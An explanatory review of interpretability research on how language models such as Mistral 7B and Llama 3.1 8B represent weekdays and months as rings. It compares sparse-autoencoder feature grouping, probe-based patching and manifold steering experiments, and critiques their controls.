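The Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in a Llama SAE without using labels. It also found an unexpected shape that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues do not name days of the week among the groups from this search. They consider grouping after training unreliable in general, and call it "a workaround, not a solution".

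### Why cosine similarity worked in one study and failed in the other

The two studies used different models, layers and SAE designs, which could be enough to explain the difference. Both results could also hold on the same SAE, because the tests measure different things.

Engels and colleagues cluster the whole dictionary, so two dissimilar features can end up in the same cluster if a chain of similar features connects them. Bhalla and colleagues compare only three features per concept. On a flat seven-day ring, the cosine is −0.22 between Monday and Wednesday, −0.22 between Wednesday and Friday, and −0.90 between Monday and Friday. These three features look unrelated in a table of similarities, but if the Tuesday and Thursday features were included, the clustering method used by Engels and colleagues would put all five in one cluster.

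The way Bhalla and colleagues choose features may widen the gap. Elsewhere in the paper, they pick each new feature by how much it explains of the variance that earlier picks leave unexplained. This favours directions that differ from those already chosen. If they chose the top three the same way, the selection itself favoured low cosine similarity.

The two papers also judge success differently. Engels and colleagues look for a recognisable ring in a plot. A ring can appear even if the cluster misses many of the features that respond to days, and they don't measure how many it misses. Bhalla and colleagues test whether a measure can be used to identify which features belong together, but their main test covers nine features and doesn't show how well the measure would work on a full dictionary. A fairer comparison would run both methods on the same SAE and count how many of the ring's features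 each one recovers.

Cosine and Jaccard similarity could also complement each other. The Jaccard similarity of two features is the number of tokens where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. Engels and colleagues suggest using whichever similarity is larger for each pair. The cosine can be high for neighbouring tiles that never fire together, even though their Jaccard similarity is 0. Jaccard similarity helps with three directions that rebuild a ring, because their cosines are −0.5 but each pair fires together on a third of the circle.

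Another option is to group directions by the subspace they share. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with k-subspace clustering, which works like k-means but fits a low-dimensional subspace to each group rather than a point. The Monday and Thursday directions can then be grouped without a chain of intermediate directions linking them, because both lie in the plane that contains the days of the week. The paper keeps only clusters with an estimated rank of at least 3, so it would discard a flat ring but could keep a cone.

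With labelled prompts, an experimenter can skip the grouping and average each feature's strength over the prompts for each day. A 2026 forum post did this in Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features predict the outputs of feed-forward layers. The seven averages formed a cleaner ring than the raw activations, but much of this apparent advantage disappeared when the author subtracted the mean from both sets of vectors, as an Anthropic researcher had suggested. The feature averages still had a tidier pattern of similarities, positive for neighbouring days and negative for all others.

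### Making the group the unit

Dalili and Mahdavi avoid the grouping problem by building groups into the SAE before training. In their subspace-aware SAE, each unit is a group of r decoder directions with r coordinates. For an activation x, the encoder computes the coordinates of every group k:

pₖ = Eₖx

A gate keeps the s groups with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the others to zero. It leaves every coordinate in the kept groups unchanged, including negative ones, and the decoder sums their contributions Dₖpₖ.

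Suppose a group contains two perpendicular directions that span the plane of the weekday circle. Monday has coordinates (1.00, 0.00) and Thursday has (−0.90, 0.43). Both vectors have length 1, so the gate has the same value for both days, and the coordinates distinguish them. A standard SAE couldn't use the −0.90 because its strengths can't be negative.

The group width is fixed in advance, but concepts differ in how many dimensions they need. Training therefore minimises the average reconstruction error plus a rank penalty:

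average ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖*

The last term is the nuclear norm of the matrix DₖEₖ, which is the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the group passes on one independent direction of its input. Penalising the sum pushes weak directions towards zero, so a group of width eight that represents a flat ring should end up using about two directions.

The penalty only partly achieves this. In an experiment on artificial data with groups of width 10, it reduced the effective rank of groups that held one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, where the ideal is 1. The effective rank of groups that held eight-dimensional concepts barely changed, from 8.1 to 7.9.

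Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a single group is the best solution when one concept is spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, the penalty is small enough, and only one group can be active. In a standard SAE, by contrast, they show that the L1 penalty can reward extra directions. The proof doesn't cover several concepts at once, or seven isolated points like the days of the week.

The subspace-aware SAE was compared with three standard designs, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active coefficients per token, which the subspace-aware SAE divided into 20 groups of six.

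| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Standard designs |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the family member, up to 6 directions | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
| Identifying the family member, up to 24 directions | 94.8% | 86.7% at best |
| Preserving the model's predictions | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Automated labelling | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

The first two rows cover ten families of words, such as weekdays, months and colours. For each family, Dalili and Mahdavi picked the units that best detected it, then trained a classifier to identify the member, for example Tuesday, from those units alone. One group scored 17 points higher than up to six standard features, but the advantage fell to 8 points when both had 24 directions.

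The selection rule also puts standard SAEs at a disadvantage, because a unit qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. A feature that fires only on Monday would normally fail, even though features like this are what let a classifier tell the days apart. The result shows that one group can both detect a family and identify its members, but not that a standard SAE has lost the information.

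The third row measures how well GPT-2's predictions are preserved when reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 100% means no loss, and 0% is as bad as setting the activations to zero. The subspace-aware SAE loses 1.3 points, about four times as much as BatchTopK. In the labelling test, a language model writes a description of each unit and uses it to predict where the unit fires. The authors suggest that groups score lower because a single description has to cover several related values. A label like "days of the week" also wouldn't show which coordinates correspond to Monday.

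Their clearest result for rings is in Mistral 7B, where the twelve month centroids form a complete ring in calendar order inside a single group of width eight. Eight groups respond selectively to month names, compared with 77 features in the SAE that Engels and colleagues trained. Each group has eight directions, making 64 in total, so most of the reduction from 77 features to eight groups comes from bundling directions together rather than using fewer of them. The months are still somewhat more concentrated in the groups than in the standard SAE. Two groups dominate around the ring and account for 67% of the eight groups' total strength on month names, while the standard SAE's twelve dominant features account for 28%.

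In GPT-2, one group of width six responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so a group doesn't have to correspond to a single concept. Dalili and Mahdavi also show a circle of months in this group, but they used calendar labels to fit the projection. Six unrelated coordinates would explain 55% of a twelve-month circle by chance, so this circle is weaker evidence than it looks.

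*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced a similar design, the block-sparse featurizer, for vision models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies a version with no separate encoder, which uses the same matrix to compute each block's coordinates and to reconstruct the activation. The directions within each block are perpendicular and have length 1, so the length of a block's coordinate vector equals the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace. Only the blocks with the longest projections stay active, so a whole colour circle, for example, can switch on as one unit.

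## Changing the day: probe, principal components and autoencoder plane compared

The probe, the principal components and the cluster of SAE features each define a small subspace in which the days lie on a ring. Engels and colleagues patched all three subspaces to see how well each changes the day the model acts on. This seems to be the only published experiment that compares a probe with an SAE on the same ring.

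### The calendar tasks

Patching the day can only redirect a calculation the model can already do, so Engels and colleagues first measured the model's accuracy. They used the same 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts as for the circular probe. A month prompt reads, for example, "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They took the day or month with the highest score as the model's answer.

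| Model | Weekday sums correct | Month sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing, so the patching experiments use only Mistral and Llama. Mistral gets every sum that adds seven days wrong, and 13 of its 18 wrong weekday answers are one day too early. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers, 18 are Tuesday or Thursday. Engels and colleagues patched all the prompts, including the ones the models get wrong. A patch may not have to change the output as much on those prompts, because the correct answer wasn't the model's top answer before patching.

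### Writing a new day onto the ring

Take the prompt "Two days from Monday is" and suppose the experimenter wants the model to act on Friday. The circular probe first reduces an activation to five principal-component scores with a matrix W, then maps these to circle coordinates with a matrix P. The patch runs the same steps backwards. It replaces the activation at "Monday" with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄)

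Here c is Friday's point on the circle, and x̄ is the average activation at the day token over all the prompts. P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which gives the smallest change in the five scores that produces a given change in the probe's output. Wᵀ turns the scores back into an activation. The bracket has PWx̄ where the published formula has x̄, because x̄ has 4,096 numbers and c has two, so the mean has to go through the probe first. Applying the probe to x* gives exactly c.

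The patched activation x* has Friday's ring coordinates and the average over all prompts for everything else, so it keeps nothing from the original activation. Each layer therefore has only seven possible patched activations, one per target day. The model can still get the number of days to add from the token "Two", which the patch doesn't change.

Each of the 49 weekday prompts gets six patches, one for each of the other days, for a total of 294. The 144 month prompts get 11 each, for a total of 1,584. For each patch, Engels and colleagues subtracted the score of the target answer, here Sunday, from the score of the original correct answer, here Wednesday. This logit difference is negative when the target scores higher.

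A patch that erased the day without writing a new one would average zero on this scale, provided no other trace of the day reached the answer. The scores would then depend only on the number of days. Patching Friday into the Monday prompt would give Wednesday's score minus Sunday's, and patching Monday into the Friday prompt would give Sunday's minus Wednesday's. These differences cancel, as they do for all the other pairs.

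### Why two dimensions beat five

Engels and colleagues compared the circular patch with three others. The first replaces only the five principal-component scores with those from a prompt that contains the target day. The second replaces the whole activation with the one from that prompt, and the third replaces it with the average activation.

In the early layers of both models, the circular patch worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing the five components. The evidence was strongest for weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token, because overwriting the day at its own token after that is too late to affect the copy.

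The circular patch beat the five-component patch, even though the plane it writes to lies inside those five components. A possible reason is that the five-component patch leaves the rest of the activation in place. The rest may still contain traces of Monday, since seven centroids can differ along six dimensions and later layers may use any of them. The circular patch averages those traces out. Engels and colleagues designed it this way to stop backup copies of the day from interfering.

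The comparison therefore doesn't show that a probe finds a better subspace than principal component analysis does. Showing that would require two more patches, a circular patch that leaves the rest of the activation unchanged and a five-component patch that replaces the rest with its average. The experiment does support the conclusion that two numbers plus an average activation are nearly enough for the model to act on a chosen day. The average still includes whatever the seven days have in common, though, such as the information that the token is a weekday.

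Even this success doesn't depend on the days being in calendar order. Suppose a model used a one-hot code with directions of length 1 and looked up its answers in a table. An experimenter could fit a probe that places the days around a circle in any order. If the probe can use all six dimensions in which the days differ, the patch for Friday has a strength of 0.43 along Friday's direction, 0.32 along each of its two neighbours on that circle, and at most 0.08 along the other four. The component along Friday's direction is still the largest, so the patch would push the model towards the right target. A good control would refit the probe with the days in a shuffled order and patch again. If the shuffled patches worked as well as the calendar ones, the logit difference would be evidence for the subspace but not for the circle.

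The error bars are also too narrow, because Engels and colleagues computed the 96% intervals as if the 294 weekday effects were independent. The effects come from 49 prompts and seven patched activations per layer.

### Sweeping the angle and the radius

The circular patch can write any point in the plane, not just the points for the seven days. For layer 5 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues replaced c with the point (r cos θ, r sin θ) and tried 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles, or about 2,000 different points. They recorded which day got the highest score at each point, and repeated this while varying the number of days to add.

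They conclude that the model uses the angle to represent the day. This fits the cone seen in the SAE reconstructions. It also means that an experimenter who gets the radius somewhat wrong can still expect the right day.

But simple readouts produce the same pattern. Suppose later layers compute one score per day, each a weighted sum of the two ring coordinates with no constant added. Doubling the radius doubles all seven scores without changing their order, so the highest-scoring day depends only on the angle. This is true whether the model then rotates the point or looks up the answer. The map also records only the highest-scoring day at each point, so it can't show whether the scores change gradually from one day to the next.

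### The probe against the SAE plane

To compare the methods directly, Engels and colleagues used the SAE plane from layer 8 of Mistral 7B and the weekday task. They fitted a circular probe inside that plane and patched with it as before. They also tried the layer 8 probes at other layers, because they expected neighbouring layers to have similar representations.

| Source of the patch | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
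|---|---|---|
| Circular probe fitted to layer 8 activations | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Circular probe inside the layer 8 SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A lower logit difference is better, and the ordinary probe has the lowest at layer 8. A difference of −2.58 means the target answer is about 13 times as probable as the original one, and −2.01 means it is about 7 times as probable. A circular probe fitted separately at each layer also did slightly better than the SAE plane throughout.

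The result reverses at layer 6, where the ordinary probe from layer 8 scores almost exactly zero, as we would expect from a patch that erases the day without writing a new one. The SAE plane works even better at layer 6 than at its own layer. Engels and colleagues take this as "intriguing evidence" that the SAE may have found something truer, or at least more robust, than their probe did.

The evidence supports the claim about robustness for one model and one task, but we can learn little from it about SAE features themselves. The "SAE probe" is a linear probe fitted with labels, and the SAE contributes only the plane in which the probe works. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing a subspace and doesn't involve any individual SAE feature.

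The SAE was also trained on far more data, over a billion tokens of varied text, while the ordinary probe was trained on 49 nearly identical prompts. A plane drawn from day tokens in ordinary text, without any SAE, might transfer between layers just as well. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) also gives evidence against the idea that SAEs find truer units in general. It compared the generalisation and data efficiency of linear probes trained on SAE feature strengths with those of probes trained on raw activations, and the results were negative for the SAEs.

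### Reading directions and writing directions

A probe can read the day perfectly and still write it badly, and this may be why the ordinary probe failed at layer 6. Suppose activations have three coordinates,

x = (cos θ + n, sin θ, n)

where θ is the day's angle and n is a nuisance, something unrelated to the day that varies from prompt to prompt. The first coordinate mixes the two. A probe trained on enough examples will learn to subtract the third coordinate from the first, because x₁ − x₃ is exactly cos θ. For the sine it just reads x₂.

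The probe can also be used to edit the activation. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest edit that raises the probe's cosine output by 1, which is to add ½ to x₁ and subtract ½ from x₃. But when a change of day raises the cosine by 1, x₁ rises by 1 and x₃ stays the same. The patch therefore makes only half the needed change to x₁, and it also changes x₃, the nuisance coordinate, by ½.

When a Monday activation with n = 0, which is (1, 0, 0), is moved to Thursday, the patch gives (0.05, 0.43, 0.95), whereas a real Thursday would be (−0.90, 0.43, 0). The probe classifies both as Thursday, as would a later layer that also subtracts x₃. A layer that uses only the first two coordinates would get an angle of 83 degrees, which is closest to Wednesday. A layer that uses x₃ for some other purpose would receive a large change that the experimenter did not intend.

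Replacing the rest of the activation with its mean reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If the mean is zero, Engels and colleagues' formula gives Thursday the coordinates (−0.45, 0.43, 0.45). The first two now point closest to Thursday, but the first, the cosine, is only half its proper size.

The loss can be much larger than half. If the nuisance enters the first coordinate three times as strongly, so that x₁ = cos θ + 3n, the probe computes x₁ − 3x₃. Its pseudoinverse then writes only 0.1 cos θ into x₁, and writes −0.3 cos θ into x₃.

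This suggests an explanation for the results at layer 6. A probe's directions depend on everything else that varies alongside the day, because the probe has to cancel that background variation. The background can change between layers even if the representation of the day doesn't, so a patch tuned to the background at layer 8 could fail at layer 6. The SAE plane comes from reconstructions of the day's contribution, so it should lie closer to the directions in which the day moves activations. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and overfitting to 49 prompts could produce the same failure.

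Experimenters can avoid the problem by fitting a second regression in the opposite direction, which predicts the activation from the circle coordinates:

x ≈ mean + u cos θ + v sin θ

The vectors u and v are the writing directions. In the three-coordinate example they are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) if n is unrelated to the day. The cleanest patch reads the old day with the probe, computes the change in circle coordinates, and adds that change along u and v, leaving the nuisance unchanged. Modell's method for learning curves from data already includes such a regression.

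A plane of writing directions, by contrast, is worse for reading the day, because projecting the activation onto the first two coordinates gives cos θ + n, which includes the nuisance. If an experimenter overwrites the projection with Thursday's (−0.90, 0.43) and leaves x₃ at 0.2, the result is (−0.90, 0.43, 0.2), but a real Thursday with that nuisance would be (−0.70, 0.43, 0.2). The best subspace for reading the day can therefore differ from the best one for changing it, even when both contain a perfect ring.

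### When a patch creates its own pathway

A patch can also produce the intended answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden value carries the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a strong connection to the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

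Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches from a run where the input was 5, along the diagonal between the first two hidden values. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the network never uses the diagonal to carry the input. The output changes because the patch takes a difference that exists only in the disconnected first value and moves half of it into the dormant second value. Replacing both values completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so patching the whole plane has no effect even though patching a line within it has a strong one.

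Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as much as possible. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the preference reverses on average.

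| Location | Learned direction | Whole activation | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the layer 8 feed-forward network | 46.7% | −8% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 123.6% | 127.5% |

Inside the feed-forward network, patching the learned direction has a large effect, but patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when we remove the part that the network's output matrix maps to zero. The matrix does this to at least three quarters of the dimensions, so such accidental effects can easily arise. In the residual stream, we instead remove the part of the direction that the three attention heads known to use this signal do not read. Patching this trimmed direction, the full direction or the whole activation there gives fairly similar results. Makelov and colleagues argue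 that residual-stream patches are less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers compute for a token has to pass through that point.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general rule. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. By this rule, the rest of the feed-forward activation in GPT-2 should contribute about −55 points. Tanyel and Ayvaz also note that other researchers dispute that the pathway is dormant, but their rule holds whether or not it is.

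They trace most such excesses to the training objective. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, and a direction learned with it in the last activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across fourteen models, the excess mostly disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

Patching the ring subspaces seems fairly unlikely to work through a dormant route. Principal components, circular probes and SAE planes are all fitted to activations without using the model's answers, so nothing in the fitting favours such a route. The patches act on the residual stream, where replacing the whole activation also works, and the circular patch has nearly as large an effect.

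The addition rule doesn't apply directly to the circular patch, because that patch isn't just one part of the whole-activation patch. It moves the ring to Friday but also moves everything else to the average. A stricter test would patch the ring plane alone, then everything except the ring plane, and compare both with the whole-activation patch. If the plane carries nearly all the information about the day that later layers use, the first patch should have nearly the same effect as the whole-activation patch, and the second should have almost none. The baselines that Engels and colleagues report don't include these two patches.

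### Steering with groups of SAE features

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the groups in their subspace-aware SAE affect what Mistral 7B writes. Their prompts repeat a sentence but stop before the day, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They intervened in layer 8 at the first mention of the day and measured the total probability that the next word would be one of the seven weekday names.

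The removal test deleted everything in the eight-dimensional subspace of the group whose activity best identifies weekday names. The probability of a weekday name fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Deleting the subspace of the second-best weekday group, of the month group or of a random group of directions left the probability between 88% and 90%. Subtracting a random vector as long as the deleted part also had almost no effect, so the size of the change can't explain the drop. The selected group clearly matters, but the model still names a weekday almost half the time without it, so some of the information must reach the answer by another route.

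For the addition test, they replaced the day with an unrelated noun such as "lamp", so that the model had no weekday to copy. They then added a vector built from the group's average contribution at weekday names.

| Vector added at twice its normal length | Probability of a weekday name |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Selected weekday group | 80.1% |
| Second-best weekday group | 11.3% |
| Month group | 8.7% |
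| Random direction | 5.9% |

At its normal length, the selected vector raised the probability to 52.0%. In sentences written for months, it also raised the probability of a weekday name from 0.1% to 43.4%. The results for months were similar. The probability rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, and removal lowered the probability from 86.1% to 40.9%.

These effects are strong and well controlled, but they concern whether the model names a day, not which day it names. Tuesday and Friday count equally as answers. If the steering vector in the addition test averages the seven days evenly, it can't select a day, because the days' positions on the ring cancel and leave only the part of the group's contribution that the days have in common.

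So these percentages can't be compared with the logit differences from the calendar sums. A comparable test would replace Monday's coordinates in the group with Friday's and check whether the model answers Friday. The group should suit this test, since a group in the same SAE holds all twelve months in a ring, and an experimenter could change the coordinates while the group stays active.

### Steering with single features

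There seems to be no published test of steering a model to a chosen day with single SAE features. Bhalla and colleagues describe steering with individual features as often ineffective or brittle. They attribute this to geometry, because if a feature covers only part of a curved shape, increasing it pushes the activation off the shape instead of along it. Their own steering experiments move activations between the centroids of two days without using SAE features.

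The difficulty may come partly from how people choose features. In the Gemma 2 models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that track the input from features that drive the output. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix shows which words the feature promotes most. A feature has a high input score if it fires on those words, and a high output score if turning it up makes the model produce them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

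The difference between reading and writing also applies to single features. A researcher looking for a Monday feature will usually search for one that fires on "Monday", which selects for reading. Writing is harder still in a calendar sum, because the feature has to make later layers use Monday as the starting day. A feature that only makes the model say "Monday" would produce the wrong answer to "Two days from Monday is".

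Broader comparisons cover concepts that don't form a ring. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models towards a described concept, reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench ratings for two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it and concepts drawn from Stack Exchange forums. The dispute suggests that results depend heavily on how the experimenter picks and sets up the features.

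Neither result applies directly to days of the week. Adding more of one direction may be enough to make a response express a concept more strongly, but changing Monday to Friday also requires removing Monday.

The experiment would be easy to run on the Mistral SAE that supplied the plane. For each target day, one could switch off every feature in the days cluster, turn on the single feature that fires most strongly for that day, and measure the logit difference on the same 294 patches. Repeating this with two features, then three, would show how many features are needed to match the SAE plane's −2.01. A fair comparison would treat the rest of the activation the same way in both cases, either replacing it with its average or leaving it in place.

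## Steering around the ring, and whether the space between days means anything

Steering tests the points between two days, whereas replacing Monday with Friday in a single step skips them. In 2026, two groups steered Llama 3.1 8B around a ring of days. One found that the model's answers follow the curve smoothly. The other concluded that the ring consists of seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them.

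### Two paths from Monday to Thursday

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and built a curve in four steps:

1. Compute the top 64 principal components of the activations from all the prompts, and reduce each activation to its 64 scores.
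2. Average the scores over all prompts with the same correct answer, which gives one centroid per day.
3. Give each centroid a coordinate u, its angle in the plane of the first two components.
4. Fit a closed cubic spline s(u) that passes exactly through the centroids.

"Two days after Monday" therefore counts towards Wednesday's centroid. The ring represents answers at the end of the prompt, whereas the patching experiments of Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token. Step 3 doesn't use the calendar order, so that order comes from the activations.

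To steer, the experimenter overwrites the last token's activation with a point π(t) and lets the model run on, for 50 values of t between 0 and 1. If h₀ and h₁ are the centroids at the start and end, and u₀ and u₁ are their coordinates, the two paths are

straight line: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curve: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Steering along the line averages the two activations, while steering along the curve averages the two coordinates and then looks up the activation at the result. Both paths connect the same two centroids, so the curve has no advantage for someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday.

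On a flat, evenly spaced ring, a third of the curve from Monday to Thursday is closest to Tuesday and another third is closest to Wednesday. The straight line passes near the centre, and only 14% of it is closest in angle to Tuesday and another 14% to Wednesday. Between neighbouring days the two paths hardly differ, because the line is never farther from the ring than 10% of the ring's radius.

Another difference is that steering along the line replaces the whole activation, while steering along the curve replaces only the 64 component scores. This should matter little for the days, because the 49 day prompts can differ along at most 48 directions, all of which the 64 components cover. It could matter for the months, because the 84 month prompts can differ along more directions than the components cover.

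### How unnatural the outputs are

At each stop, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the probability of each of the seven days and put everything else into an eighth category, "other". They needed a standard for what the model's outputs normally look like. For this they averaged the outputs of unmodified runs by correct answer, took square roots of the probabilities, and fitted a second closed curve through the seven results. The distance of an output p from this curve is

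D(p) = the smallest value of −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) over all points q on the curve

where the sum runs over the eight categories. D is 0 for an output on the curve and grows as the overlap shrinks. The measure of unnatural output, which they call energy, is the sum of D over the 50 stops, averaged over 16 prompts and all pairs of days.

| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the line |
|---|---|---|
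| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

If the model normally puts all its probability on the right day, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday overlaps best with a pure "Monday", which gives D = −log √0.5 = 0.35. The line's total of 0.93 over 50 stops is less than three such outputs would produce, and the curve's 0.34 is about what one would produce. Straight-line steering is clearly worse, but most of its outputs are probably close to normal.

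When steering follows a straight line between distant days, probability jumps partway along from one day to another that isn't its neighbour, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes become more probable than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, shows this for a path from Monday to Friday. Steering along the curve instead moves the probability through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn.

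The flat ring explains part of this, because the signal for any day is weak near the centre. The bend in the ring probably explains more. Each day also differs from the others in directions outside the main plane, so a blend of Monday and Thursday contains little that is specific to Tuesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. They started from a straight line between two centroids and adjusted 10 control points until the outputs matched 20 targets along the path. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means lying exactly on that curve, it scored 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for the straight line. For months the scores were 0.75 and 0.32.

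### Would seven unrelated directions pass the same tests?

If the model used a one-hot code, with a separate direction for each day, an experimenter could still draw a closed curve through the seven directions in calendar order. Steering along that curve would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday, because the curve runs through their centroids, while steering along a straight line would skip them. The standard for normal outputs is also a curve through the seven days in calendar order, so the curved path would also match it better than the straight line.

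The energy scores therefore show that visiting the days in order helps, which isn't surprising, but they are weak evidence that the parts of the curve between the days mean anything. An even split between Monday and Tuesday counts as normal because the fitted curve passes close to it, whether or not the model ever gives that answer unprompted.

A useful control would be to steer along straight segments from each day to the next. If this path scored as well as the spline, the benefit would come from passing through the seven day positions rather than from the curve between them. Wurgaft and colleagues don't seem to have tried this.

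They also report that, for weekdays, distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. But any two curves that pass through seven roughly evenly spaced days in the same order will have similar distances along them.

The reverse test is better evidence because many different activations could presumably make the model answer "Tuesday", yet the search ended up fairly near the ones that occur naturally. The setup made this more likely, though, because the target outputs already included the days in between and the search could only move within the 32 leading principal components.

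*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested points from all around the curve, including the stretches between days. It blended random points from the curve into the activations of four models and had another model rate the resulting text. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines whether the text mentions a day, is fluent, and follows the instruction, and how varied the days are. The curve scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, more than any other method. In Llama 3.1 8B it scored 1.71, less than all five methods that sampled a cloud of points around the average of the days (1.75 to 1.81), so activations evidently don't have to stay on the ring to produce sensible text about days. The ratings also can't show whether the text changes gradually between two days, since a sudden switch from Monday to Tuesday would score just as well.

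### Early and late in the day

Engels and colleagues had already looked for meaning in the space between days. In the rings they recovered with SAEs, the days sit in clusters at the corners of a heptagon, and they remark that nothing lies between neighbours. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the top two principal components of the activations for the days alone. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

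Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that the model can place intermediate times where they belong on the circle. If so, the circle would represent time as a continuous quantity, and "Monday" would name one stretch of it. But they tested this only with a plot. They didn't compare the results with phrases unrelated to time, or intervene to check whether the model uses the shift.

Bhalla and colleagues added a little causal evidence. When they moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day's centroid to the next day's, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the output words changed smoothly.

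A smooth change in probability is weaker evidence than it looks if the intervention is close to the output, because the remaining layers may do little more than compute each day's score as a weighted sum of the activation's components. In that case, if Monday's score is 4 higher than Tuesday's at Monday's centroid and 4 lower at Tuesday's, Monday's share of the two days' combined probability is 98% at its own centroid, 88% a quarter of the way to Tuesday's, 50% at the midpoint and 12% at three quarters. A similar smooth change happens between any two directions, including those of a one-hot code. To test whether the model treats a halfway point as a meaningful value, an experimenter has to intervene early enough for later layers to process it.

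### Seven steps instead of a smooth turn

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim did this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026). Their main prompts are 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. They avoided calendar arithmetic because a question whose answer must be a day might force the model to choose one. On calendar arithmetic questions, the model gives the seven day names 74% of the probability at the point of the answer. In the new sentences, it gives them only 2% at the full stop, where the response was measured.

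They fitted a closed spline through the seven centroids at the day's own token in layer 2, then shifted the activation a by

x = a + σ(u) − c

where c is the centroid of the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the target point on the spline. Unlike overwriting, this keeps whatever else the activation holds.

Moving the activation around the ring at constant speed changed the output in steps. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. The activation at the full stop in layer 28 followed the same pattern, and the contrast became sharper from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 instead gave a much smoother response.

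They also repeated the experiment on the calendar questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the starting day at layer 2 again gave steps, and steering the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth curve, so the wording of the prompts doesn't explain the disagreement. This comparison changes the token as well as the layer, but the answer ring can't be tested at layer 2 because the model hasn't computed the answer by then.

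To map the sensitivity in more detail, they used the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the layer 28 activation for any tiny change in the layer 2 activation. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity in all directions at once. They computed this size on a grid of 56 angles and 17 radii and found seven minima, one at each day. The low-sensitivity regions extend outwards past the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

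The next table shows how many times more sensitive the model is between the days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

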